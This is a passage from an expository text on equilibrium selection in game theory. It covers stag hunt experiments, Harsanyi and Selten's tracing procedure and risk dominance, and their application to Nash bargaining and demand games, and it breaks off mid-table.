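The game in the third row has the same threshold of 2/3 as van Damme's stag hunt. Nearly half of the students hunted stag in it at first, but few still did by the end. Payoff dominance therefore fails as a general prediction. Risk dominance does better, but it isn't reliable near the middle of the range. Students chose stag less often in the fourth game, where it was risk-dominant, than in the second, where it wasn't. Overall, they chose stag more often when it was the better choice under more beliefs, though the relationship was weak in the games where hare was risk-dominant.

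In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, students who played one game per round chose stag more often than students who faced the same game as one of sixteen. The paper also pools eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In the games where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. Paying participants in a way designed to make them risk-neutral had little effect, so differences in risk aversion probably don't explain these results.

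Charness tested Aumann's argument with 252 participants in Barcelona. Each player got 90 if both took the risky action and 70 if both played safe. If only one played safe, that player got 80 and the other got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent a written message stating which action they intended to take. Pairs reached the better equilibrium 86 per cent of the time with these messages and between 13 and 21 per cent of the time without them.

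Participants did not simply feel bound by what they had written. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative. Behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to choose their action before writing the message.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing?*. In their experiment both players sent messages, and, as in Aumann's example, each had to be at least 7/8 sure that the other would take the risky action for it to be worth taking. By Charness's account, participants announced the risky action 81 per cent of the time but took it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they couldn't communicate. In a similar game where a player who played safe gained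 nothing from misleading the other, 77 per cent of choices were risky. Players in that game also needed to be slightly less sure of each other, 4/5 instead of 7/8, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap.

Aumann's argument allows a rational listener to disbelieve the promise but does not require it. A sender who expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise. Trust and distrust are both self-consistent, so whether talk helps depends on what people already expect of each other.

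### What payoff dominance can settle in bargaining

In the demand game, payoff dominance eliminates the equilibrium in which both players demand all 100 units, since an equal split is better for both. Moving to the equal split doesn't require trust, because demanding 50 is never worse than demanding 100 if the other player will demand either 50 or 100.

Payoff dominance also eliminates the randomized equilibrium in which each player demands 30 or 70. Bargaining breaks down when both demand 70, and 40 units go unclaimed when both demand 30, which happens more than a quarter of the time. Each player values this equilibrium the same as a certain 30 units, so both would prefer an equal split. Not every efficient split is better for both, since Player 2 would rather play the randomized equilibrium than accept 20 units from an 80:20 split.

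Payoff dominance can't rank the efficient splits, because a split that gives one player more gives the other less. Choosing among them is more like the battle of the sexes than the stag hunt. The 1988 book and Harsanyi's later theory treat payoff comparisons differently, but this doesn't affect the choice among efficient splits, which has to depend on risk or some other criterion.

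## The tracing procedure and the full Harsanyi–Selten theory

The product of deviation losses can compare two equilibria when each player has two actions. Bargaining games usually have many more, and a complete theory must also handle ties, randomized equilibria and games with several stages. Harsanyi and Selten (1988) intended *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* to give one solution to any noncooperative game, and to cover cooperative games too, since these can be rewritten as noncooperative bargaining games. The core of the theory is the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi published in 1975. It starts from the players' first guesses about each other and adjusts their plans until they form an equilibrium.

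### Three demands on the theory

As van Damme explains, the theory follows from three demands. It must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, the recommendations must form an equilibrium, and it must apply to every game regardless of the context. Harsanyi and Selten call the last demand the assumption of endogenous expectations, which means that the solution may depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, not on local custom, the names of the actions or what the players did before.

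These demands can leave both players worse off, as in the battle of the sexes. The players' positions are interchangeable, so the solution must treat them alike. In the only equilibrium that does so, each player chooses their preferred action with probability 2/3. They then coordinate with probability 4/9, and each gets 2/3 on average, whereas even the less fortunate player gets 1 at either of the other equilibria. Both would do better with a convention, such as letting the older one choose, but the theory excludes conventions that are not part of the game.

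The theory ignores history for the same reason. Suppose player 1 turns down a guaranteed payoff of 1.5 to play the battle of the sexes. The theory still predicts an average payoff of 2/3 from that game, so player 2 must conclude that player 1 made a mistake. Under forward induction, player 2 would instead take the refusal as evidence that player 1 expects to get 2. Van Damme regards both views as coherent but incompatible.

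### How tracing works

Harsanyi (1976), in *A solution concept for n-person noncooperative games*, describes the solution in two steps. The theory first assigns each player a prior, which gives a probability for each of that player's actions and represents what the other players initially expect. The tracing procedure then turns these priors into an equilibrium.

A player could simply choose a best response to the prior. But if everyone does this, their choices may not be best responses to each other. The tracing procedure therefore moves gradually from the priors to the players' actual plans. At stage t, a player's payoff from an action is:

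(1 − t) × (expected payoff if the others follow the prior) + t × (expected payoff if the others follow their current plans)

At t = 0, only the prior matters, so each player faces a simple decision and there is normally just one equilibrium. At t = 1, the players are in the original game. The procedure follows the equilibrium from t = 0 to t = 1, and the solution is the equilibrium it reaches there. Van Damme suggests interpreting t as the players' confidence in the current plans.

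In the stag hunt, a player should hunt stag only if the other will do so with a probability of at least 2/3. Suppose the prior probability of hunting stag is 0.5 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2. Player 1 plans to hunt stag because 0.8 is above 2/3, while player 2 plans to hunt hare because 0.5 is below it. These plans are not an equilibrium, so one of the players will have to switch.

Player 1 gets 3.2 from stag and 2.8 from hare against the prior, but 0 from stag and 2 from hare against player 2's actual plan. Stag is worth 3.2(1 − t) and hare is worth 2.8(1 − t) + 2t. These are equal at t = 1/6, when player 1 switches to hare. Player 2 would not have switched to stag until t = 1/3 and now has no reason to, so both players hunt hare from then on.

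| Prior that player 1 hunts stag | Prior that player 2 hunts stag | Plans at t = 0 (player 1, player 2) | First to switch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | stag, stag | nobody | stag |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | hare, hare | nobody | hare |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | stag, hare | player 1, at t = 1/6 | hare |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | stag, hare | player 2, at t = 1/6 | stag |
| 0.5 | 1 | stag, hare | both, at t = 1/3 | no unique path |

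One sixth of all possible pairs of priors lead to stag, and five sixths lead to hare. The procedure can therefore reach either equilibrium, and the choice of prior matters at least as much as the tracing.

### When both players switch at once

In the last row of the table, the path splits at t = 1/3. One branch leads to stag, one to hare, and one to the equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability 2/3. This version of the procedure, called linear tracing, then has no unique answer. *Two simple proofs of the feasibility of the linear tracing procedure* (Herings, 2000) gives direct proofs that at least one path always runs from start to finish, so the procedure can fail only when there is more than one. This happens for very few priors, which in the stag hunt lie on two line segments within the square of all possible pairs.

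Harsanyi designed logarithmic tracing to deal with these cases. It adds a term to each player's payoff:

ε × (1 − t) × α × (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the player gives to their actions)

Here ε is a small positive number, and α is the most the player could ever gain by changing only their own action. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so every player always plays every action with positive probability. This makes the path smooth. The procedure follows it to t = 1 and then shrinks ε to zero. For priors of 0.5 and 1, it leads to the randomized equilibrium.

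Harsanyi and Selten claimed that this always works, but Schanuel, Simon and Zame found gaps in the argument in *The Algebraic Geometry of Games and the Tracing Procedure* (1991). According to van Damme, they showed that the path need not be a simple curve and that the limit might not exist. They also repaired the argument by proving that the construction works for all but finitely many values of ε. Whenever linear tracing gives a unique answer, logarithmic tracing gives the same one.

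The details of the logarithmic term can affect which equilibrium is selected. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies a related procedure without a separate prior. Players start by giving every action the same probability, then put increasing weight on their payoffs. If two players receive nonzero payoffs only when they choose the same action, the procedure selects the action with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs.

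Suppose action A pays 16 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while action B pays 5 to each. The square roots add up to 5 for A and 4.47 for B, so this procedure selects A. The products of the deviation losses are 16 for A and 25 for B, so B is risk-dominant. If we divide all of player 1's payoffs by 16, which doesn't change player 1's preferences, the sums become 2 for A and 2.80 for B, and the procedure selects B. Harsanyi's version avoids this problem because α changes in proportion to the player's payoffs.

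Researchers also use logarithmic tracing to compute equilibria. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends it to games with several stages. The method follows a smooth path to an equilibrium that can survive small mistakes by the players.

### Where the first guesses come from

To compare two equilibria, A and B, Harsanyi and Selten construct the prior from the game. Each player imagines that the others already know which equilibrium is the solution. Player 1 believes it is A with some probability z, and chooses a best response to that belief. Player 2 doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The prior probability that player 1 will take an action is the share of values of z for which that action is best. If tracing from these priors leads to A, A risk-dominates B. If it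 leads to a third equilibrium, neither dominates the other.

In the stag hunt, stag is the better choice only if z is above 2/3, so the prior probability that each player hunts stag is 1/3. Both players then plan to hunt hare at t = 0 and never switch, which makes hare risk-dominant.

We can check that this agrees with the product rule for any game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria. As before, the deviation losses are a₁ and a₂ at (A, A), and b₁ and b₂ at (B, B).

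1. Player 1 chooses A if z is above b₁/(a₁ + b₁), so the prior for player 1 choosing A is a₁/(a₁ + b₁). Likewise, the prior for player 2 choosing A is a₂/(a₂ + b₂).
2. At t = 0, player 1 plans to choose A if player 2's prior is above player 1's threshold, so if a₂/(a₂ + b₂) is greater than b₁/(a₁ + b₁).
3. Multiplying out, this is true exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than b₁b₂. The condition for player 2 is the same.

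Unless the products are equal, both players therefore plan for the same equilibrium from the start, so the tracing procedure has nothing to adjust. The outcome then depends entirely on the assumption that all values of z are equally likely. This assumption is open to question. If the players thought z was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, perhaps because stag pays more, the prior for hunting stag would be 5/6 and both would hunt stag.

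With more than two players, the theory also has to specify how a player's beliefs about different opponents are related. Suppose three hunters each get 1 from hunting stag if all three do so and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always pays x. In Harsanyi and Selten's construction, player 1 believes that both of the others will hunt stag with probability z, and that otherwise neither will. Stag is then the better choice if z is above x, so the prior probability that each hunter chooses stag is 1 − x. But the tracing procedure treats the other two hunters as independent, so the probability that both hunt stag becomes (1 − x)². The solution is for all three to hunt stag if (1 − x)² is greater than x, which requires x to be below 0.382.

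Werner Güth objected to the assumption that the other players will move together and proposed instead that each player hold an independent belief about each opponent. This lowers the cutoff in the example to about 0.212. Both constructions use only the mathematical structure of the game, so assuming endogenous expectations doesn't settle which is right.

### From a game to its solution

The full theory uses tracing in several places. For a game with several stages, it treats each of a player's decision points as a separate agent with the same payoffs and expectations. It then proceeds as follows:

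1. **Perturb the game.** Assume that every agent takes each of its actions by mistake with a small probability ε. With three actions and ε = 0.01, an agent makes a mistake 3 per cent of the time. Every point in the game then has some chance of arising, so nobody can rely on a threat they would never have to carry out. Solve this game using the steps below, and let ε shrink to zero.
2. **Decompose it.** Look for groups of agents whose incentives depend only on each other. Solve the smallest groups first, put their solutions in their place, and solve what remains.
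3. **Reduce it.** Remove every inferior action, meaning one for which some other action is a best response to a strictly larger set of beliefs. Replace actions that are equivalent with an equal mixture of them. If the game now splits into groups, return to step 2.
4. **Find the candidates.** Look for the smallest sets of actions that contain every best response to beliefs confined to the set. In each of them, trace from the point at which players give all their actions the same probability. A strict equilibrium is a set of this kind on its own, so it is always a candidate.
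5. **Compare the candidates.** Keep those that the fewest others dominate, giving payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Repeat until no more candidates drop out.
6. **Replace ties.** If several candidates remain, trace from the average of their strategies to get a single new candidate. Compare it with the ones that dropped out in the last round.

In the stag hunt, steps 2 and 3 change nothing, and the two candidates are stag and hare. Stag wins in step 5 because payoff dominance comes first. In the battle of the sexes, neither candidate dominates the other, so step 6 leads to the randomized equilibrium.

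Step 2 matters in van Damme's three-player example, where player 3 should end the game before the other two can coordinate at player 3's expense. Players 1 and 2 form a group, so the theory solves their game first, and player 3 ends the game. The equilibrium that all three prefer to this outcome never becomes a candidate.

The theory gives sensible answers in some applications. For example, when several firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market, its solution is that the firms with the lowest entry costs enter, up to the point where entry becomes unprofitable.

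But each step can have side effects. Van Damme points out that an action can be dominated in the original game (some other action is never worse and sometimes better) but not in the perturbed one. The solution can therefore include actions that a sensible player would avoid. Duplicating a strategy can also change the solution. Harsanyi and Selten relied on an unpublished working paper for the claim that the solutions converge as ε shrinks.

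The solution can also jump when a small change in the game causes a different step of the procedure to determine it. Van Damme and Güth applied the theory to a job market in which workers can use education to show employers that they are productive. If few workers are unproductive, there is only one candidate, in which both types choose the same level of education. Once the share of unproductive workers passes a threshold, a second candidate appears, in which the types choose different levels. It risk-dominates the first, so the theory selects it instead.

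### Risk dominance can run in a circle

Comparing equilibria two at a time works well only if the results can be ranked. Van Damme notes that in larger games they sometimes can't be, because risk dominance need not be transitive. The following symmetric game is a simple example. Each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
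| Choose B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Choose C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A player who leaves (A, A) for B loses 4, while a player who leaves (B, B) for A loses 2. The products of the two players' losses are 16 and 4, so A risk-dominates B. In the same way, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A. Payoff dominance doesn't break this cycle, because all three equilibria have a payoff of 4.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory still selects a solution, since step 6 applies to any tie. The players choose each action with probability 1/3 and get 2 on average, half of what any of the three equilibria would give them. Without action C, the theory would select A and both players would get 4. So adding an option that loses to B can stop the players from coordinating on A.

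Later theorists tried to avoid these cycles. Van Damme describes a theory by Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen (1989), which measures each player's resistance to leaving an equilibrium. The player would stay as long as the probability of the others switching to a rival equilibrium did not exceed this resistance, which in the stag hunt is 1/3 at stag and 2/3 at hare. For each equilibrium, the theory lists the resistance of every other equilibrium against it, from strongest to weakest, and selects the equilibrium whose list is lowest. Ranking whole lists makes cycles impossible. But the theory must first combine the players' individual resistances into a single number, and the solution can depend on how it combines them.

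Selten (1995) proposed axioms that determine a unique way of combining them, though only for a restricted class of games. His measure agrees with risk dominance when two players have two actions each, but not always in larger games.

### A proof that consistency rules out selection

Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, raised a more general difficulty. They considered three conditions that a theory might satisfy:

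- One-person rationality: in a game with only one player, the player maximizes their payoff.
- Non-emptiness: every game has at least one solution.
- Consistency: if some players commit to their part of a solution, the other players' parts are a solution of the game that remains.

Only the theory that accepts every Nash equilibrium satisfies all three, so any theory that selects among equilibria must violate at least one. As van Damme explains, this is because one can pick any equilibrium of a game and embed the game in a larger game whose only equilibrium includes that equilibrium.

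For example, suppose the stag hunt also has a warden who can close the forest. If the warden closes it, hunting stag yields nothing and hunting hare yields the same payoff as before. The warden then gains 1 if player 1 hunts stag and loses 1 if player 1 hunts hare. If the warden leaves the forest open, the warden gets 0.

If player 1 hunts stag with a probability above 1/2, the warden closes the forest, and player 1 does better to hunt hare. If the probability is 1/2 or less, player 2 does better to hunt hare, and then so does player 1. So the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare while the forest stays open. By non-emptiness, this must be the solution. If the warden commits to leaving the forest open, the original stag hunt remains, so by consistency both players hunting hare is a solution of the stag hunt.

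A different warden can impose a fine that makes hunting hare worse than getting nothing, and prefers to do so unless player 1 is at least three-quarters likely to hunt stag. With this warden, the only equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag, so stag is a solution too. Any consistent theory must therefore include both stag and hare as solutions, rather than select one.

Consistency seems the easiest condition to give up. The warden's ability to respond gives the hunters a reason to hunt hare, and this reason disappears once the warden is committed. Harsanyi and Selten require a weaker condition, which applies only to groups whose incentives don't depend on anyone else. The two hunters don't qualify while the warden can close the forest. But without consistency, the theory's advice can depend on whether one treats a third party as a player or as a fixed part of the situation, even if the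 third party does the same thing in both cases.

### Can the players find the solution?

Harsanyi presented tracing as a model of how rational players coordinate their plans and expectations. This interpretation is hard to maintain if players can't carry out the procedure. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium selected by linear tracing is PSPACE-complete, even with two players who each have an obvious best action at t = 0. The problem is thus as hard as any that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems.

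Finding even one Nash equilibrium is also difficult, but a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. By contrast, there is no obvious quick way to check that an equilibrium is the one at the end of the path. The path can also double back, with t falling before it rises again, and the number of reversals can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

These results concern the worst case. The small games in this section take only a few lines of arithmetic, so the difficulty matters less for them than for the claim that the theory covers every game.

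### A simplified version in use

A theory that gives one answer for every game is a useful benchmark because it makes predictions without data on how people behave. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) used a modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's theory as a benchmark when testing whether AI models, prompted to reason at different strategic depths, could predict people's choices in unfamiliar games.

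They defined 883,320 two-player games, sampled 1,500 of them and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. In one game, each player chooses a number from 5 to 14 and receives that number of points minus two, plus 10 more if the two numbers differ by exactly 6. On average, the AI agents assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the selected equilibria did. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard model of limited reasoning, so the equilibria were not an especially weak benchmark.

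The modified procedure leaves out much of the original theory and doesn't perturb, decompose or reduce the games. It groups the equilibria, discards groups that are worse for both players, and then drops those without a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. If several groups remain, it selects the one with the lowest score on a risk-dominance index. If the scores are equal, it takes whichever the computer listed first. The procedure uses tracing only as a last resort, which is hardly ever necessary.

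The published formula for the index can't rank two equilibria in which no player randomizes. Every term multiplies the probabilities of two different actions within the same strategy, and at least one of these is zero if the player doesn't randomize, so all such equilibria score exactly zero. The choice between them then depends on their order in the list. This conflicts with endogenous expectations, since the order in which a computer finds the equilibria is not part of the game. The comparison with human choices is therefore weak evidence about Harsanyi and Selten's own theory, especially about tracing.

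## Risk dominance applied to bargaining games

In a simple bargaining game over 100 whole units, the candidates in Harsanyi and Selten's procedure are the 99 efficient splits that give both players something, since each is a strict equilibrium. The procedure excludes the over-demanding and randomized equilibria because any set of actions that contains all the best responses to itself also contains one of these splits. Payoff dominance can't rank the splits, so the procedure chooses between them by risk dominance alone.

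### The unanimity game

Suppose each player in the unanimity game is unsure whether the other will name split A or split B. Naming any third split would guarantee disagreement, so each player's best choice is always A or B. We can therefore ignore the other splits and apply the product rule for games with two actions.

If one player leaves A while the other stays, their proposals no longer match, and the player who left loses their entire gain from A over the disagreement point. This is their deviation loss at A. Multiplying the two players' deviation losses gives A's Nash product, and the same is true of B. A therefore risk-dominates B exactly when A has the larger Nash product.

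Kamijo credits this theorem to Harsanyi and Selten. The theorem also rules out the cycles that risk dominance can produce in other games. Of any two splits, the one with the larger Nash product risk-dominates the other, so the split with the largest Nash product dominates all the others.

In the running example, the Nash product is 384.9 for a 66.7:33.3 split and 353.6 for an equal split. Player 1 should name the Nash split if they are at least 43 per cent sure that player 2 will name it too. Player 2 prefers the equal split, so they need to be at least 55 per cent sure that player 1 will name the Nash split before naming it themselves. The theory treats all degrees of confidence as equally likely, so player 2 expects player 1 to name the Nash split with probability 0.57, and player 1 expects player 2 to name it with probability 0.45. Both probabilities are above the required levels, so both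 players name the Nash split, even though it gives player 2 the smaller share.

| | Expected utility from naming 66.7:33.3 | Expected utility from naming 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Player 2 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

Both players name the Nash split. Player 2 would prefer an equal split, but player 1 is too unlikely to name it for player 2 to take the risk.

Two splits can tie for the largest product. If two risk-neutral players divide 101 indivisible units, 51:50 and 50:51 have the same product, and both risk-dominate every other split. As in the battle of the sexes, under the theory, the players then have to randomize, and they may fail to agree.

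### The demand game

Harsanyi and Selten used the unanimity game as a simplified version of Nash's demand game. In the demand game, mismatched demands can leave part of the total unclaimed instead of causing breakdown, so a player's loss from deviating no longer equals their gain from agreement. The table shows the players' utilities when each demands their share under either the Nash split or the equal split.

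| | Player 2 demands 33.3 | Player 2 demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 66.7 | 66.7, 5.77 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 demands 50 | 50, 5.77 | 50, 7.07 |

At the Nash split, player 1 loses 16.7 by lowering their demand to 50 and player 2 loses 5.77 by raising theirs, for a product of 96.2. At the equal split, player 1 loses 50 by raising their demand and player 2 loses 1.30 by lowering theirs, for a product of 64.9. The Nash split still risk-dominates the equal split, but neither product is a Nash product.

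Kamijo proved that the two games always give the same ranking. The first part of the proof shows that the players can ignore all other demands. Suppose player 2 believes that player 1 will demand either 66.7 or 50. A demand of 33.3 always succeeds, so any lower demand only yields less. A demand between 33.3 and 50 succeeds only if player 1 demands 50, in which case demanding 50 would also succeed and yield more. A demand above 50 always fails. So player 2's best choice is 33.3 or 50, and similar reasoning applies to player 1.

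The second part compares the products. Suppose player 1 gains a from split A and b from split B, with a > b, and player 2 gains c from A and d from B, with d > c.

1. At A, player 1 loses a − b by switching to the lower demand, and player 2 loses c by switching to the higher one. The product is (a − b)c, or ac − bc.
2. At B, player 1 loses b by switching to the higher demand, and player 2 loses d − c by switching to the lower one. The product is b(d − c), or bd − bc.
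3. The difference between these products is ac − bd, which is the difference between the Nash products of A and B.

The term that cancels, bc, is the product of the players' gains when both make the lower demand and leave part of the total unclaimed. In the example, bc is 288.7. Subtracting it from 384.9 and 353.6 gives 96.2 and 64.9, so the gap is 31.3 in both games.

The demand game also supplies what Zeuthen's theory lacked, the players' beliefs about whether the other will insist. Player 1 should insist on 66.7 only if the probability that player 2 will insist on 50 is below 0.25, which is player 1's risk limit. Player 2's limit is 0.18. Since the theory treats all degrees of confidence as equally likely, each player expects the other to insist with a probability equal to the other's limit. Player 1 therefore faces a risk of 0.18, which is below their limit, and insists, while player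 2 faces a risk of 0.25, which is above theirs, and concedes. The argument assumes these beliefs rather than deriving them from rationality.

An earlier result by Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich covered two standard families of utility functions for risk-averse players. Kamijo's proof doesn't require risk aversion. If player 2's utility were the square of the units they receive, for example, the Nash product would have a single peak at 33.3:66.7, and that split would be risk-dominant.

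Kamijo also suggests applying the result to people who care about what others receive. This works in the unanimity game but can fail in the demand game. Suppose both players are risk-neutral, but player 1 also values each unit player 2 receives at half a unit of their own. The Nash product is higher for a 10:90 split (4,950) than for 30:70 (4,550). Yet 30:70 risk-dominates 10:90 in the demand game, because its product of deviation losses is higher (1,400 against 1,100). The proof requires that a successful demand of 10 be worth the same to player 1 whatever player 2 demands, but here it is worth less when player 2 demands 70 than when player 2 demands 90.

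### An outside option for one player

The theory doesn't always lead to the Nash formula. Suppose two risk-neutral players divide one dollar and player 1 has an outside option worth α. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten's solution gives player 1 the larger of √α and 1/2. With an outside option of 36 cents, player 1 gets 60 cents. If we instead treat the 36 cents as player 1's disagreement payoff, the Nash split gives player 1 (1 + α)/2, or 68 cents.

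The difference comes from when the option expires. The square root can be derived from a unanimity game in which player 1 either takes α or names a division, and gets nothing unless player 2 names the same division. Player 1 therefore gives up the option by entering the negotiation, which fits the phrase "transaction costs on one side" in the subtitle of *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 7* (Selten, 1984), an early version of a chapter of the book.

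To see how the theory reaches 60 cents, compare it with 68 cents:

1. Player 1 will ask for 60 cents only if they are at least 60 per cent sure that player 2 will agree, since otherwise the 36 cents are worth more. For 68 cents, they need to be 53 per cent sure. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to ask for 60 with probability 0.40, to ask for 68 with probability 0.47, and otherwise to take the option.
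2. Player 2 would keep 40 cents under the first split and 32 under the second. Offering 60 is worth 16.0 cents on average and offering 68 is worth 15.1, so player 2 plans to offer 60.
3. Player 1 initially expects player 2 to offer 60 with probability 0.56. Asking for 60 is then worth 33.3 cents and asking for 68 is worth 30.2, so player 1 plans to take the 36 cents.
4. The tracing procedure gradually gives more weight to player 2's actual plan. At t = 0.1, asking for 60 is worth 36 cents. Player 1 switches to it, and neither player changes plans again.

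In general, step 2 compares values of (1 − x)(1 − α/x), where x is player 1's share. The first factor is what player 2 would keep, and the second is the probability that player 1 will ask for x instead of taking the option or asking for the other share. A larger x leaves player 2 with less but makes player 1 more likely to negotiate. The product is largest at x = √α.

An option worth less than 25 cents has no effect. If player 1 is only 50 per cent sure of getting half a dollar, asking for it still has an expected value of 25 cents, so doubt about which of two nearly equal splits to name does not make player 1 leave the negotiation.

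| Value of the option (α) | Player 1's share if bargaining forfeits the option | Player 1's share if the option remains after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The unanimity theorem applies to the last column because α is the disagreement payoff there. Harsanyi and Selten's theory would therefore select the Nash split in that game too. The two columns describe different games, so the gap between them isn't evidence against the Nash formula. But it does show that an outside option's effect on the bargain depends on both its size and whether the player can still use it after the talks fail.

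### One seller and several buyers

Another application involves a seller with one indivisible object, which is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to each of n identical buyers. According to van Damme, the theory's solution is a sale at this price:

price = (2ⁿ − 1) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1 + n)

The formula follows from a game in which everyone names a price. The object goes to a buyer who named the same price as the seller. If several buyers did, one is chosen by lot.

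With two buyers, the solution is a price of 0.60, as a comparison with 0.50 illustrates. Because the seller prefers the higher price and the buyers prefer the lower one, the theory initially assigns probability 0.55 to the seller naming 0.60 and 0.44 to each buyer naming it. But the seller needs only one buyer to match, and the probability that at least one buyer names 0.60 is 0.69. The seller's expected payoff is therefore 0.415 from naming 0.60 and 0.401 from naming 0.50. Each buyer also does slightly better with 0.60, expecting 0.170 instead of 0.164, because the seller is more likely to name 0.60 and the other buyer is less likely to compete for the object at that price. Together, these advantages outweigh the higher price.

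The theorem about Nash products also holds for unanimity games with more than two players. If the sale required all n buyers to name the seller's price, the theory would select a price of 1/(n + 1), which maximizes the product of all the players' gains.

| Number of buyers | Price if one matching buyer is enough | Price if all buyers must match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
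| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Additional buyers help the seller under the first rule, but each has a veto under the second. The first rule is much closer to an ordinary market, and its price approaches the object's full value as the number of buyers grows. Even so, a price of 0.60 seems low for two buyers. If they could outbid each other, either would gain by offering slightly more than 0.60, and competition would push the price up to 1. The game prevents this because a buyer who offers more than the seller asks gets nothing.

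### Was the Nash split built in?

Harsanyi and Selten designed their general theory of rational play with bargaining in mind, which makes its selection of the Nash split less impressive. Nash had already suggested in 1953 that one could choose among the equilibria of the demand game by "studying their relative stabilities". Van Damme writes that the wish for a solution with the "Nash product property" was an important guiding principle for Harsanyi and Selten. They originally defined risk dominance in games with two actions by the product rule, so the unanimity theorem follows almost directly from this definition.

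One defence of the product rule is that it also follows from four axioms that do not mention bargaining. However, these axioms are similar to Nash's. Both sets include symmetry. Rescaling a player's utilities changes no best replies, so best-reply invariance implies Nash's scale invariance. Comparing two splits without regard to the others has much the same effect as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who rejects Nash's axioms could reject these for the same reasons, so the second derivation adds little independent support.

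The other defence is based on how players form their first guesses. The choice between the Nash split and the equal split is very sensitive to the assumption that all degrees of confidence are equally likely, even though that assumption seems neutral. Suppose equal division is slightly more prominent, so that each player's confidence that the other will name the Nash split is uniformly distributed from 0 to 95 per cent instead of 0 to 100. In the unanimity game, both players then choose the equal split. The Nash products of the two splits differ by less than 10 per cent, so even a small bias in expectations can reverse the result.

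Selection criteria with a different purpose need not lead to the Nash product. In *Unanimity Games and Pareto Optimality*, Kalai and Samet use a refinement called persistent equilibrium to study a unanimity game in which players who fail to agree can try again a limited number of times. According to van Damme's summary, the players reach an efficient agreement in any symmetric persistent equilibrium if they have at least as many attempts as there are possible agreements. This result is useful when some agreements are bad for everyone, but it doesn't help to choose between 66.7:33.3 and 50:50.

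The charge of circularity is therefore largely correct for the unanimity game. It is less damaging to the theory as a whole, because the same assumptions give definite answers in games they were less obviously designed for, such as those with an outside option or several buyers. Those answers depend on the players' alternatives and on whose agreement is needed, and applying the two-player Nash formula to the total would not produce them. But for the division of 100 units, the theory mainly clarifies what players would have to believe for the Nash split to be the less risky choice. It gives them little reason to believe this if they expect each other to favour equal division.

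## Selection by small amounts of noise

Harsanyi and Selten had to assume what the players initially believe about each other. Another approach is to make the game slightly uncertain, work out how rational players would respond, and see which equilibrium they approach as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. The players may be unsure which demands are feasible, what the other player will demand, or how much each outcome is worth. A tiny amount of uncertainty can eliminate all but one equilibrium, and the form of the uncertainty determines which one survives.

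### Nash's smoothed demand game

In the demand game, demands that total 100 units succeed and demands that total 100.01 fail. In Nash's smoothed game, demands that total 100 or less still always succeed, but the probability of success falls quickly towards zero as the total rises above 100. We can imagine that the players know there are at least 100 units but are not sure whether there are slightly more.

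Let h be the probability that the demands succeed, and let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities the players demand, measured as gains over the disagreement point. Player 1's expected gain is u₁h and player 2's is u₂h. A higher demand is worth more if it succeeds but is less likely to.

1. Player 1's best demand satisfies h + u₁ × ∂h/∂u₁ = 0. At this point, raising the demand by 1 per cent lowers the probability of success by 1 per cent.
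2. Player 2's best demand satisfies h + u₂ × ∂h/∂u₂ = 0. In equilibrium, u₁ × ∂h/∂u₁ therefore equals u₂ × ∂h/∂u₂.
3. Raising u₁ by 1 per cent while lowering u₂ by 1 per cent then leaves h unchanged. If h depends only on how far the demands exceed what is feasible, this change is a movement along the efficient frontier once the smoothing has almost vanished. The Nash split is the only point where a small transfer has this effect.

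In the running example, at an equal split, player 1 needs 0.5 more units to raise their utility by 1 per cent. Player 2 has square-root utility, so the same gain takes about 2 per cent more units, or 1 unit. A risk of failure just large enough to stop player 1 from asking for more will therefore make player 2 want to ask for less. At 66.7:33.3, both need about 0.67 more units for a 1 per cent gain, so the same risk deters both from asking for more.

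Duman and Trockel work through one smoothing function, h = exp(−(γ − 1)²/ε). Here γ is the number that both utility demands must be divided by to become just feasible, and ε controls the amount of smoothing. The smoothed game has only one equilibrium, in which each player demands γ times their utility at the Nash split and γ(γ − 1) = ε. This gives the following demands, in units, for the running example.

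| Smoothing (ε) | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
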